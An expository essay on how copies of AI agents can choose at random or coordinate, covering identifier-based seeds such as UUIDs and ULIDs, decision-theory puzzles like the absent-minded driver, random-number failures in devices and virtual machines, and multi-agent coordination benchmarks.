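If an agent acts at random with probability one third on every input, a single run of a copy predicts its choice correctly in five cases out of nine, while always guessing "does not act" is correct in six. The same happens if the agent applies a strict rule to a random identifier and the copy reads a different one. Predicting the agent's choices therefore requires its input as well as access to the model.

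In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested rock-paper-scissors on versions of Llama 3.1, an older family of models that answered without reasoning. The opponent was a program that read the probability the model assigned to each move and then played the move that beat the most likely one. A player who chose uniformly at random would break even on average. The 70-billion-parameter version that Meta had trained to follow instructions lost 67% of rounds and won 17%. Before that training, the same model lost 49% and won 34%.

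In a game of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, the program found the instruction-trained model 69% of the time, compared with 14% for a random hider. These models had no identifier to use, and the program couldn't foresee the token-sampling draw, but their move probabilities were so uneven that it could often guess the move anyway. West and Potts measure this by the probability of the most likely move, which is the simulator's success rate for a single input.

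Reading the probabilities is harder with a reasoning model, because its choice may depend on hundreds of randomly sampled tokens earlier in its reasoning. No single token's probability then gives *π*(*x*), so a simulator would have to estimate it from repeated runs.

Philosophers have debated for decades how to choose against such a predictor. In 1969 Robert Nozick published a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Nozick saw that a player might try to escape prediction by choosing at random, so he added that the closed box is also empty if the predictor expects this. His examples of random choice were tossing a coin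 and deciding according to whether the next object the player happens to see is blue.

The blue object is an improvised seed, and Nozick treats it like the coin. But the two may differ for a predictor that simulates the player. If the simulation includes the player's surroundings, the predictor knows what the next object will be and can work out the choice, which it can't do for a coin toss it can't foresee.

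In another well-known case, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978, a man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow. Death, who predicts people very reliably, will be waiting in the city where he expects the man to go. Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds a coin that Death can't predict, which the man can use for a small fee. Using the coin raises his chance of survival from almost zero to one half.

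Ahmed argues that the man should obviously pay for the coin, and that causal decision theory, which evaluates options by what they would cause, wrongly implies that he shouldn't. Whatever the man believes about where Death is waiting, at least one city seems to offer an even chance of survival for free, so on this theory the coin is never worth its price.

Suppose the man instead chose by whether the number on his travel permit was even or odd. If Death could not learn the number, this method would protect him as well as the coin does, at no cost. If Death had seen the permit and knew the man's habit, the method would not protect him at all.

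## How much the inputs of separate copies differ

Copies of an agent can choose independently if each uses a private identifier, but they can all make the same choice if they use a shared one. In real use, their inputs often match in some places and differ in others. Their choices are then independent only if the extraction rule uses a part that differs and if that part varies at random rather than following a pattern.

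### Where the random digits are

Common identifier formats have their random digits in different places. The table follows the UUID standard by Davis and colleagues and the specification in *Universally Unique Lexicographically Sortable Identifier*.

| Format | First 48 bits | Remaining 80 bits |
|---|---|---|
| UUID version 4 | Random | 74 random, 6 fixed |
| UUID version 7 | Creation time in milliseconds | 74 mostly random, 6 fixed |
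| ULID | Creation time in milliseconds | 80 random |

In a version 7 UUID, the time fills the first 12 of the 32 hexadecimal digits. At 15:00 UTC on 25 September 2026, 1,790,348,400,000 milliseconds had passed since the start of 1970. In hexadecimal this is 01a0d9149580, so every version 7 UUID from that millisecond begins with those digits. The largest number that fits in 48 bits is about 281 trillion, so the value fraction of these identifiers is

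1,790,348,400,000 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 0.0064 ≈ 1/157

The random digits in a version 7 UUID can change its value fraction by less than one part in 281 trillion. Two copies with UUIDs from the same afternoon therefore have different identifiers but practically the same value fraction, so a threshold rule gives both the same result. With a target of one third, every copy following the rule would act until about the year 4943.

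A rule that used the last four digits would avoid this. Those digits are usually random in version 7, so each copy would independently have a one in three chance of getting a value in the lowest third of the range. Divisibility by three would also work, because it depends on all the digits, including the random ones.

Some generators make the last digits less random. The UUID standard lets software replace some random bits with a counter when it creates several identifiers in one millisecond. In the monotonic version of ULID, each further identifier from the same millisecond is the previous one plus one, so neighbours may differ only in their last character. These identifiers alternate between even and odd, and exactly one of any three in a row is divisible by three.

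Choices that follow such a pattern aren't independent, but the pattern could help a group that wants a third of its members to participate. If four agents had consecutive numbers and followed the residue rule, one or two of them would participate. Their expected loss would be 0.014, a quarter of the 0.056 for independent draws.

### Different identifiers with the same date

Ezaki and colleagues tested the effect of a common date in the group task, with a target of one third. They gave each of the four agents in a group its own version 7 UUID, all from the same millisecond on 25 September 2026. They ran 64 groups for each model.

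| Model | Participation | Loss | Loss due to wrong average rate | Unanimous groups | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 95% | 0.385 | 0.375 | 78% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 0.368 | 0.351 | 73% | 73% |
| Luna | 42% | 0.060 | 0.008 | 11% | 14% |

Sol and Gemini, which follow thresholds, participated almost every time. Their losses were nearly seven times the loss from independent draws with probability one third, and far higher than their losses would have been with a single shared random identifier (0.211 and 0.192). Luna partly relies on remainders, which depend on the random digits, and its loss was close to that of independent draws.

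Sol's and Gemini's groups were unanimous about as often as groups of independent agents with such high participation rates would be. Almost all of the loss came from *bias*, meaning that the average participation rate was wrong, and almost none came from covariance between the agents' choices.

With a shared random identifier, by contrast, the average rate was right but the choices were correlated. Both failures arise because the rule uses something the copies share. Which failure occurs depends on whether that shared part changes from group to group. A new random identifier for each group falls in the lowest third of its range for about a third of the groups, so the errors cancel out in the average. The leading digits of a date change too rarely for that. The first two digits of a version 7 UUID have been 01 since 2004 and will stay so until 2039, and the first four change only about every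 50 days.

A rule could also use a part of the timestamp that changes quickly, such as the twelfth digit of a version 7 UUID, which changes every millisecond. Copies launched in the same millisecond would share that digit, but it would vary between batches. If the agents acted on 5 of its 16 possible values, about a third of batches would act. All the copies in a batch would make the same choice, with almost no bias in the overall rate.

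Unlike a correlation, a bias would soon show up in the participation rate.

The researchers used single agents' answers to predict losses of 0.376 for Sol and 0.340 for Gemini. The simpler forecast that had worked well for shared identifiers gave only 0.191 and 0.182, because it didn't account for the identifiers' digits.

The field's name also mattered. In a later run, the same UUIDs led Sol to participate 93% of the time and Gemini 96% when the field was called agent_id, but 54% and 16% when it was called record_id. An operator therefore can't work out the bias from the date alone.

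### Agents numbered one to four

In another condition, the four agents in each group had the numbers 1 to 4 as identifiers. These numbers are close to zero relative to the range of 128-bit values, so under the threshold rule nearly every agent should participate. On that basis, the researchers forecast losses of 0.369 for Sol and 0.342 for Gemini.

The forecast was wrong. Sol's agent 1 participated in 92% of groups, agent 2 in 2%, agent 3 in 100% and agent 4 in 34%. Sol evidently treated the numbers as small integers. Of the 138 reasoning summaries that the researchers received for this condition, 88% mentioned remainders or divisibility. Divisibility by three would explain why agent 3 always participated and agent 2 almost never did, but not why agent 1 usually did.

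Sol's loss was 0.075. About three-quarters of that came from its agents participating 57% of the time on average instead of 33%. If each agent had participated at random with a probability of 57%, the loss would have been 0.117. Sol did better because its agents had nearly fixed roles, which reduced the variation between groups, and no group was unanimous. Gemini participated 22% of the time and had a loss of 0.043, slightly lower than independent draws with a probability of one third would give.

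Inputs can differ between all copies in a group without supplying any randomness, as the counters did. Every group contained the same four numbers, so anyone who had watched a few groups could have predicted that agent 3 would participate and agent 2 would not. Over many rounds, agent 3 would do much more of the work.

### Changing the date and the target

If Sol and Gemini respond to the date in a version 7 UUID, changing the date should change their choices. Ezaki and colleagues tested this by showing single agents UUIDs from three dates and setting four unusually low targets. Under the threshold rule, participation should follow a staircase pattern.

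| Creation date | Value fraction | Target 1/120 | Target 1/145 | Target 1/170 | Target 1/220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2016 | 1/194 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 25 September 2026 | 1/157 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1 January 2036 | 1/135 | Yes | No | No | No |

Each date had 32 identifiers that differed only in their random bits. Without hyphens, Sol's choices matched the prediction in all 12 combinations of date and target. It participated in 95% of cases where the identifier was below the target and 0.5% where it was above. The first two digits aren't enough to make this comparison, because the identifiers from September 2026 begin with 01a0, while in hexadecimal 1/145 begins with 01c3 and 1/170 with 0181.

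Gemini responded in the same direction but less often. It participated in 41% of cases below the target and in none above it. The researchers had predicted 90% and 13%. Luna's response was even weaker, with a difference of 27 percentage points.

When the researchers added the standard hyphens to the UUIDs, Sol's participation below the target fell from 95% to 38%, although the numbers were the same. Sol still never participated above the target. Hyphens had an even larger effect in the audit task.

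Version 7 UUIDs created between mid-2014 and about 2059 have numeric values between 0.5% and 1% of the maximum possible value. A rule that selects requests whose UUIDs fall below the target percentage should therefore select every current request at a 1% target and none at 0.5%. At the 1% target, Sol selected 37 of 48 requests when the UUIDs were written without hyphens and none when they had hyphens. At the 0.5% target, it selected none in either format.

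A possible explanation, suggested by Sol's reasoning summaries, is that the hyphens helped it recognise the time-ordered format and look for more random digits. In the hyphenated form, the version digit comes right after the second hyphen. With hyphens, 73% of the summaries mentioned the time or the version, and 95% mentioned the final digits. Without hyphens, 8% mentioned the time or the version, 27% mentioned the final digits, and 78% mentioned the leading digits.

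To test this, the researchers made some hyphenated identifiers whose last 16 bits were in the lowest 0.5% of their range. Sol selected between 46% and 67% of these requests. Ordinary identifiers rarely end that way, so selecting none of 48 is consistent with a rule that uses the last digits and selects at the right rate. The same requests could therefore be reviewed at a rate of 77% or at a rate close to the one the policy sets, depending on whether the software printed hyphens.

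ULIDs also start with the time, but Sol selected only 3 of 48 requests with ULIDs at the 1% target. Of its summaries for these requests, 83% mentioned the final characters and none mentioned the leading ones. Davis and colleagues advise that software treat UUIDs as opaque unless it needs to interpret their contents. An agent that improvises a seed from an identifier uses those contents, so its behaviour can depend on details that the format's designers expected nobody to use.

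### One hundred copies in an hour

Clock times differ between copies in a similar, partial way. Suppose 100 copies start independently at random times within an hour, and each uses its start second as a seed. There are 3,600 possible seconds, so any two given copies share a seed with probability 1/3,600. But there are 4,950 pairs among 100 copies, and the probability that at least one pair shares a second is

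1 − (3,599/3,600) · (3,598/3,600) · … · (3,501/3,600) ≈ 0.75

This is the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday.

The 75% figure matters when a match between any two copies would do damage. If each copy named its output file after its start second, there would be a 75% chance that one copy overwrote another's work. The one-in-3,600 figure matters when an operator cares about two particular copies, such as two reviewing agents that each use their start second to choose which tickets to sample from an archive. They would choose the same sample only once in 3,600 runs.

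Neither figure is a problem for a yes-or-no choice. If the start times are independent, a fixed rule applied to them gives independent choices, even though some copies will share a second. Suppose the rule acts on 1,200 of the 3,600 seconds. Copies that share a second always agree, but this is exactly offset because copies in different seconds agree slightly less often than independent draws would. Two copies therefore both act one time in nine, the same as with independent draws.

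Independent start times are a strong assumption. A scheduler might launch ten batches of ten copies, each batch at a random second. Each copy's start time is as hard to guess as before, with 11.8 bits of min-entropy. But all copies in a batch make the same choice, so the average correlation between two copies is about 0.09 and the hundred copies vary as much as ten independent ones. Min-entropy measures only the uncertainty about one copy's seed, not whether other copies share it.

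### What agents at work can read

The documentation that Ezaki and colleagues surveyed gives examples of the fields available to deployed agents, but doesn't show how often agents would use them as seeds. Many of these fields are counters. The project-tracking system Jira labels issues with a project code and a number, such as ABC-123, and the workplace software ServiceNow puts a prefix such as INC before its record numbers. Agents see different numbers unless they are working on the same issue.

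Identifiers that begin with a timestamp are also common and may become more so. PostgreSQL 18 and Python 3.14 can both generate version 7 UUIDs, which have this format. Python puts a 42-bit counter before 32 fresh random bits, so a rule that uses the last eight hexadecimal digits would still work.

The database MongoDB uses another format, which begins with the time in seconds as a 32-bit number and ends with a counter. Identifiers created in September 2026 had a value fraction of about 0.42. A threshold of one third would select no record created since May 2015, while a threshold of one half would select every new record until January 2038. Because the counter comes last, a rule based on the last digits could follow the order of creation.

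Separate copies of an agent can see the same identifier even if it was generated randomly. For example, software that tracks an operation across several services often gives the operation a trace identifier, which a web standard recommends generating randomly. A trace identifier looks like a version 4 UUID without hyphens, but all agents working on the same operation could see the same one. The payment company Stripe uses payment identifiers that look random, but it doesn't document how it generates them.

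Dates are even less useful. According to Anthropic's documentation, its web and mobile apps give Claude the current date, so every conversation in the apps on the same day can contain the same date. Its API does not, so an agent that uses the API sees a date only if the operator or the task provides one.

How an operator starts the copies determines which of these fields repeat:

- A *retry* usually sends the same prompt again, including the task identifier and any date the operator wrote into it. Only a field that the software creates anew for each attempt will differ.
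- A *fork* leaves only later messages to differ, such as the results of separate searches.
- A *batch launch* may give each copy a new identifier, but if that identifier starts with the time, the leading digits will be nearly the same for all of them.

The documentation that Ezaki and colleagues surveyed did not specify how agents should choose at random. An agent would have to judge which fields differ between copies, and it often can't tell from one prompt. In the group task, for example, the prompt did not indicate whether an agent_id was unique.

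### Devices and virtual machines that started alike

Computers have had this problem even with a proper random-number generator. A generator needs an unpredictable starting state, and many copies of a machine can start in the same state.

In *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues scanned the public internet and collected encryption keys from 12.8 million web servers and 10.2 million machines that accept remote logins. About 61% of the web servers used the same key as another machine, often for harmless reasons, such as both machines belonging to the same company. But about 44,000 of the web servers (0.34%) seem to have generated the same keys as others because their random-number generators had failed.

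Most of the vulnerable machines were routers, firewalls and similar devices. These often generate keys when they first start up, and they have no keyboard or mouse to provide unpredictable events. The researchers found that Linux's generator could give completely predictable output at this stage. Devices of the same model could then produce the same "random" numbers.

Partial overlap was worse than a complete match. In RSA, a common encryption method, a public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. If two devices generate the same first prime but different second ones, their public keys look different, but anyone can find the shared prime by calculating the largest number that divides both products. For example, the largest number that divides both 77 and 91 is 7, and dividing by 7 gives the other primes, 11 and 13. This calculation takes only microseconds even for real keys,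 which are hundreds of digits long.

An attacker can look for a match between any two keys, so the probability that some pair overlaps matters more than the probability that a given pair does. Heninger and colleagues had about 11 million distinct RSA keys, which make about 60 trillion pairs. Checking the pairs one by one would have taken 30 years, but a faster algorithm took 5.5 hours on one processor core and recovered the private keys of 66,540 machines.

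A fault in Debian Linux, made public in 2008, had a similar effect. According to Heninger's *Random number generation done wrong* (2017), the cryptographic keys generated on affected machines depended only on the type of machine and the process ID, so only 294,912 keys of each size were possible. If all were equally likely, about 640 keys would give an even chance that two were identical.

Virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a real one, are a closer parallel to forked conversations. An operator can save a *snapshot* of a virtual machine, including its memory, and resume it repeatedly. In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) opened a web browser in a virtual machine, took a snapshot, and resumed it twice, visiting a different secure site each time.

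Firefox sent both sites the same secret number in every trial, although each connection's encryption keys depend on that number. The numbers differed if the user moved the mouse about 100 pixels after the snapshot, because Firefox added fresh randomness after every 100 mouse events. The other browsers tested on Windows always sent different numbers to the two sites, but sometimes sent the same number when they visited one site twice. Comparing only different sites would not have revealed this repetition.

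Ristenpart and Yilek also examined the web server Apache. By default, it seeded its random number generator with the time in seconds, its process number and part of its memory, then split into several processes that each inherited a copy of the generator's state. Each process added the same three kinds of information again before it handled a request. If the server ran twice from one snapshot, only those additions could make its random numbers differ. Ristenpart and Yilek used repeated numbers to extract a server's secret signing key remotely.

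*Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which Linux's random-number generator produced the same bits each time a virtual machine resumed from a snapshot. An agent could therefore call a random-number tool correctly and still get the same result as the other copies if an operator had cloned the virtual machine that runs the tool.

Identifiers can have the same fault, because software generates them with random numbers too. Davis and colleagues advise programmers to give the random number generator a new seed after a process forks. Otherwise, two processes could issue the same version 4 UUID, and agents that received it would share a seed that looked private to each of them.

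## Whether copies should agree, differ or choose independently

Whether a shared seed helps or hurts depends on what the choices are for. The routers and firewalls that Heninger and colleagues found all needed different keys, so any overlap between their seeds did harm. Agents that share out a list of jobs also need to make different choices, but agents that answer one customer's messages on different days may need to make the same choice each time.

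### One draw for everything, or a fresh draw each time

Suppose the support desk wants to compare two reply templates by sending half of its customers only A and the other half only B. An agent could use the customer number as its seed, sending A if the number is even and B if it is odd. This fixes every reply to that customer in advance, as if the agent had tossed one coin at the start and written down a complete plan. Strictly speaking, game theorists use the term *mixed strategy* only for a random choice among complete plans. In a *behavioural strategy*, the agent makes a fresh draw at each decision instead.

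An agent that remembers everything can do the desk's job either way. It can toss a coin for a customer's first message and look up the result for later ones. In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved more generally that if a player has *perfect recall*, meaning that it never forgets what it knew or did, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that gives each outcome the same probability, whatever the other players do. To construct it, the player takes each action with the probability that the mixed strategy would give it, given the player's own earlier actions. In the example, the first reply is A with probability one half, and each later reply is A with probability 1 after an A and 0 after a B.

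The construction fails if the player can't remember those earlier actions. If an agent without memory sends each customer two replies and tosses a fresh coin to choose the template for each, half of its customers will get one of each template. If it uses the customer number as its seed instead, each customer gets the same template both times, and the agent needs no memory. Correlated choices raised the losses in the group task, but they help the desk here.

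In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) say that a player has perfect recall if any two situations that look alike to the player follow the same history of decisions and actions. An agent meets this condition if its context holds everything it has seen and done. It can fail to meet it if a program repeats a request from scratch or trims old messages to save space.

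They also ask when randomness helps a decision maker who has no opponent. A single draw at the start never does, because its expected payoff is an average over complete plans, and the best of those plans does at least as well. The desk needs a draw only because it wants to try both templates. A fresh draw each time a decision comes up can beat every fixed plan, but only if the decision maker is *absent-minded*, which means that the same decision can come up twice in one sequence of events and the two occasions look identical. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this result to Isbell (1957). If a decision comes up at most once, the expected payoff is linear in the probability of each action, so either 0 or 1 does at least as well as any probability in between. If it comes up twice, the probability is multiplied by itself, and the best value may lie between 0 and 1.

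### The absent-minded driver

In their best-known example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second exit off the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

A fixed plan can't get him home. If he plans to exit, he will do so at the first opportunity and get 0, and if he plans to continue, he gets 1. But suppose he makes a fresh draw at each exit and continues with probability *p*. He then reaches the motel with probability *p*² and gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so his average payoff is

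*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3*p*²

A fair coin gives him 1.25. The best value of *p* is 2/3, which gives 4/3.

An AI agent could easily be in this position. Suppose a program makes a new call to an agent after each failed payment and asks whether to close the account. Closing it after one failure loses a good customer, closing it after two is ideal, and never closing it is tolerable. If the prompt doesn't mention earlier failures, the agent can't tell the first from the second, like the absent-minded driver. If it bases its choice on the account number, it will choose the same way both times, so it will close the account at the first failure or not at all. The average payoff is then *p*, which can't exceed 1, so using the account number is no better than never closing the account.

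The table adds two cases in which the driver has more to go on.

| What the driver uses at each exit | Best average payoff |
|---|---|
| A fixed plan | 1 |
| One draw for both exits | 1 |
| A fresh fair coin | 1.25 |
| A fresh draw with the best odds | 1.33 |
| Labels that alternate between odd and even | 2 |
| Knowledge of which exit it is | 4 |

With alternating labels, the exits carry consecutive numbers, but the driver doesn't know where the numbering starts. He decides to exit at even numbers. Half the time the first exit is even and he gets 0. Otherwise he passes the first exit, leaves at the second and gets 4, for an average of 2. This is better than any independent draw because the two choices always differ.

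Physicists have reached the same figure using quantum particles. In *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux* (2017), the driver carries two particles and measures one at each exit, leaving if he gets a 0. The particles are *entangled* so that the measurements always give opposite results, so he leaves at the first exit half the time and at the second the other half. *Quantum entanglement, indistinguishability, and the absent-minded driver's problem* extends the advantage of entangled particles over ordinary random draws to any number of intersections and any payoffs. For two exits and these payoffs, consecutive numbers do as well as the particles.

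A clock can act as any of these devices. Suppose the driver exits if the minute is even. If the exits are an odd number of minutes apart, his choices alternate and he averages 2. If they are an even number apart, both choices are the same and he averages one half, which is worse than always driving on. If he doesn't know the distance and thinks both cases are equally likely, he averages 1.25, as with a fair coin. If he remembers when he left the bar and knows the road, he can use the clock to work out which exit he has reached.

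### Seeds that sometimes coincide

An agent's seed may also repeat on some occasions and not on others, for example if a retry sometimes gets a new identifier. Let *s* be the probability that both decisions use the same seed, and suppose that the draws are otherwise independent. The average payoff is then

*s* · *p* + (1 − *s*) · (4*p* − 3*p*²)

A little calculus gives the best probability of continuing as (4 − 3*s*) / (6(1 − *s*)), and the payoff at that probability is

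(4 − 3*s*)² / (12(1 − *s*))

With no repeats, the best payoff is again 4/3. If seeds repeat half the time, the driver should continue with probability 5/6, and his payoff falls to 1.04. At *s* = 2/3, the best probability of continuing rises to 1 and the payoff falls to 1. If repeats are more common, he should always continue, because randomizing lowers his payoff.

The first formula also holds if *s* is the correlation between the two choices. When Sol read the same prompt twice, its answers had a correlation of about 0.84. If the same correlation held in the driver's problem, it would be well above two thirds, so a forgetful copy of Sol that saw the same identifier at both exits would gain nothing by trying to randomize. Luna's correlation of about 0.20 in the group task would still allow a payoff of 1.20. The alternating labels correspond to a correlation of −1, which copies can't reach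 through shared input alone.

### The plan and the moment of choice

The driver could calculate all these averages in the bar. At an exit, the calculation can give a different result, which is why Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox. Suppose he has planned always to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now would be worth 2 on average, while his plan gives 1, so he wants to change his mind, although nothing unexpected has happened.

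Random plans have the same problem. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so at any exit he thinks he is at the first with probability 3/5. If he could pick a new probability for this exit and any later one, he would continue with probability 1/3. The only probability he would not want to revise is 4/9, which has an expected payoff of only 1.19 when he evaluates it at the bar.

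Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that the driver controls only what he does at his current exit and should take his behaviour at the other one as given. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 there. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

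In a reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept that this assumption is plausible but see no compelling reason to make it the only one. The driver will face an identical situation at the next exit, so a change of mind now may well be evidence about what he will do then. This doubt is stronger if he uses a shared seed. When he applies a strict rule to one identifier, his choice at one exit determines his choice at the other, whereas with fresh draws, continuing now gives him no evidence about the result at the other exit.

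An operator who writes a prompt for many copies is like the driver planning his trip in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an interpretation by Isbell that fits this case well. In it, the decision maker is an organization whose agents share its interests, act at different times and need simple instructions. The relevant payoffs are then those the driver calculates in the bar.

Itzhak Gilboa's version of the problem separates the two occasions by replacing the driver with two agents, either of whom may be called first. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this game has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, the same as with the alternating labels. The original driver can't achieve this because he has no way to know which agent he is.

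### Dividing the work

Copies that run side by side with identical prompts are absent-minded in the same sense. One can treat them as a single decision maker who faces the same decision once per copy and can't tell the occasions apart. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defines the *degree of absentmindedness* as the most times such a decision can come up in a single play of the game. The driver has a degree of two, and a hundred identical copies have a degree of a hundred.

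Copies with labels that tell them apart don't need randomness to play optimally as a team. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), a game played by a team is a decision problem with imperfect recall but without absentmindedness, so some fixed plan is optimal. Team members know who they are, even if they don't know what the others have seen, whereas copies with the same prompt don't know which copy they are.

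Angluin's result that identical deterministic machines can't choose a leader also applies to copies that have neither labels nor randomness. If all the machines start in the same state, run the same program and have the same view of their neighbours, they all send the same messages in the first round. They therefore receive the same messages and end the round in the same state. The same thing happens in every later round, however well the machines reason, because they all reason identically.

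With independent randomness, they can succeed by luck. If *N* copies each pick one of *K* tasks, with equal probability for every task, then all the picks differ with probability

(1 − 1/*K*) · (1 − 2/*K*) · … · (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

If copies choose tasks independently and uniformly at random, the chance that they all pick different tasks is given by the birthday problem. Two copies choosing from eight tasks differ in 87.5% of cases. Four copies all pick different tasks about half the time when there are ten tasks, but only 9% of the time when there are four. *Theory of Scene* proves that no other shared distribution does better. Copies that favour one task do worse. For example, if two copies each give one of eight tasks a probability of one half and split the rest evenly among the other seven, they differ in only 71% of cases.

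A shared draw is useless when copies need to take different tasks, because it sends them all to the same one. Unique indexes guarantee different choices if the copies agree on the order of the tasks and each knows that the others follow the same convention. For example, if four copies are numbered 1 to 4, copy 1 can take the first task, copy 2 the second, and so on, without communicating or drawing anything.

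Agents with different random identifiers can still choose the same task. If four agents each divide their UUID by four and use the remainder to pick one of four tasks, the chance that they all pick different tasks is about 9%, the same as with independent random draws. If every agent could see all four UUIDs, each could sort them and take the task that matched its own UUID's place in the list, so no two would choose the same one. This works with any four different identifiers, including consecutive ones from the same millisecond.

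### What a label adds

*Theory of Scene* measured the effect of a label. In its main test, two copies of the open model Qwen3.5-35B had to take eight targets, such as coloured balls, within ten steps. They chose at the same time and exchanged no messages. In the competitive setting, the copies had to differ, because a target counted only if exactly one of them chose it. In the cooperative setting, both had to choose the same target in the same step. A mixed setting contained both kinds of target. An episode succeeded only if the copies took every target.

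In the competitive setting at temperature zero, agents given ordinary prompts failed in every episode, whether or not the prompts labeled one agent Leader and the other Follower. The labels distinguished the agents but didn't assign them targets, so both chose the most obvious ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again.

*Theory of Scene* proposes a reasoning format to fill this gap. Each agent first works out whether the roles already divide the work, and then whether each target needs one agent or all of them. From this it derives a plan for the whole team, in an order that the other agent can also reconstruct, and takes the share that belongs to its own role. Here is how the format compared with two alternatives, at a temperature of 0.7 and with labels in every case:

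| Reasoning format | Must differ | Must agree | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the most useful action | 41% | 97% | 57% | 64.7% |
| Predict the partner, then respond | 73% | 87% | 54% | 71.1% |
| Derive a plan for the team | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99.6% |

An agent that has to choose differently from its partner can't rely on predicting the partner's choice if the partner is a copy. If it expects its partner to take the red ball, it may switch to the blue one, but its partner has made the same prediction and switches too. The agents' predictions were right more than 90% of the time when they had to agree, but only about 30% of the time when they had to differ.

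Agents still needed labels to complete competitive episodes reliably in the new format. At temperature zero, agents with identical prompts completed 0.7% of these episodes. When one agent was called A0 and the other A1, they completed 92.7%, and when they were called Leader and Follower, they completed all of them. Each pair of labels supplies one bit of information. When the agents had to agree, they always succeeded, with or without labels.

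Raising the temperature did not help the unlabelled agents, which completed 13% of competitive episodes at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. They failed because their choices were far from uniform. *Theory of Scene* concludes that randomness can never replace a real distinction between the agents, which is true of this model's token sampling but not of good random numbers. If both agents had drawn uniformly from the remaining targets at each step, they would have avoided a collision with probability 7/8 when eight targets were left, 5/6 with six, 3/4 with four and 1/2 with two. They needed four steps without a collision and had ten steps in total, so they would have finished about 98% of episodes.

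Private identifiers could supply those random numbers, but only if the agents, like the driver, made a new draw each time the same decision came up. Suppose each agent instead divides its identifier by the number of remaining targets and uses the remainder as a position in the list. If both identifiers are even or both are odd, the agents will make the same choice when two targets are left, if they haven't collided already. Nothing changes after a collision, so they will repeat that choice until time runs out. If one identifier is even and the other odd, they never collide. This rule would complete exactly half of all episodes, compared with 98% for fresh draws.

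In another test, one agent saw the targets in reverse order. Agents that picked the most useful action now succeeded in 95% of competitive episodes, up from 41%, and in none of the cooperative ones, down from 97%. They had mostly been choosing whatever came first on their list, so whether they agreed depended mostly on the list order rather than the task. With the team plan, agents still completed 99% of competitive and 93% of cooperative episodes, often because both sorted the names alphabetically and used that order instead.

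The researchers obtained these results with their own method on their own benchmark. The method was also close to perfect on three other open models, with 9 to 26 billion parameters, but none is a frontier system. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled agents, in which only the label changed, is more reliable than the comparison with rival methods.

### Waiting, notes and node numbers

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find their own way to differ. It arranged 3, 5 or 11 agents in a ring and told each to choose one of two colours so that it differed from its neighbours. With an odd number of agents, at least one pair of neighbours must match, so the best possible result is exactly one matching pair.

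If three agents are all red and all switch, they all become blue, and in the next round they all switch back. To break this cycle, some must switch while others stay. The researchers compared the models with simple programs, one of which changes colour with a fixed probability of 0.3. If three agents of the same colour each switch independently with this probability, the chance that at least one switches and at least one stays is 1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³ = 0.63. Any such result is optimal in a ring of three. If the three agents shared one random draw, they would all switch or all stay, so they would always have the same colour.

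Each agent saw its own history and that of its neighbours, and wrote private notes for the next round. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, wrote rules such as waiting one turn to see whether the neighbours resolve the conflict. It scored between 58% and 73% for closeness to the optimum, where 0% means no improvement on the starting position. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model without reasoning, scored below 5% on every ring. The random program beat o3 on all three rings, scoring 75% to 83%, but o3 almost never made things worse after an improvement.

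Waiting alone can't break the symmetry, because agents that all wait stay alike. Something had to make some agents wait and others switch. Sampling noise at a temperature of 1 may have done this, perhaps with a lasting effect, since a small difference between two agents' notes would carry over to every later round. The node numbers could also have done it, because they were in every prompt. In a few additional runs, an agent based on GPT-5.1 wrote down a rule that if all the colours kept matching, the agent with the smallest node number should switch and the others should stay. Parsaee and colleagues describe these runs as preliminary, and they repeated even the main experiments only five times each.

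The smaller model o3-mini had always failed on the ring of three, but it escaped in two of three trials when the researchers put o3's final notes in its prompt. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that an operator could write such a convention into the prompt instead of hoping that each copy will discover it.

### Copies that want to match

Copies of a model are much better at agreeing than at differing. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for giving the same answer as a partner, and others were rewarded for giving a different one. In the results discussed here, each model's partner was a copy of itself.

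| Reward | Copies of a model that gave the same answer | People who gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| For matching | 72% | 31% |
| For differing | 27% | 3.5% |

Two copies that tried to differ still matched 27% of the time, about as often as if they had drawn at random from fewer than four answers. Random choice would have been a safe strategy. Ballestero and colleagues prove that a player who chooses uniformly among *n* answers matches the partner with probability 1/*n*, whatever the partner does, and that no strategy can guarantee a better result in either game. With the letters of the alphabet, a uniform choice would differ from the partner's 96% of the time.

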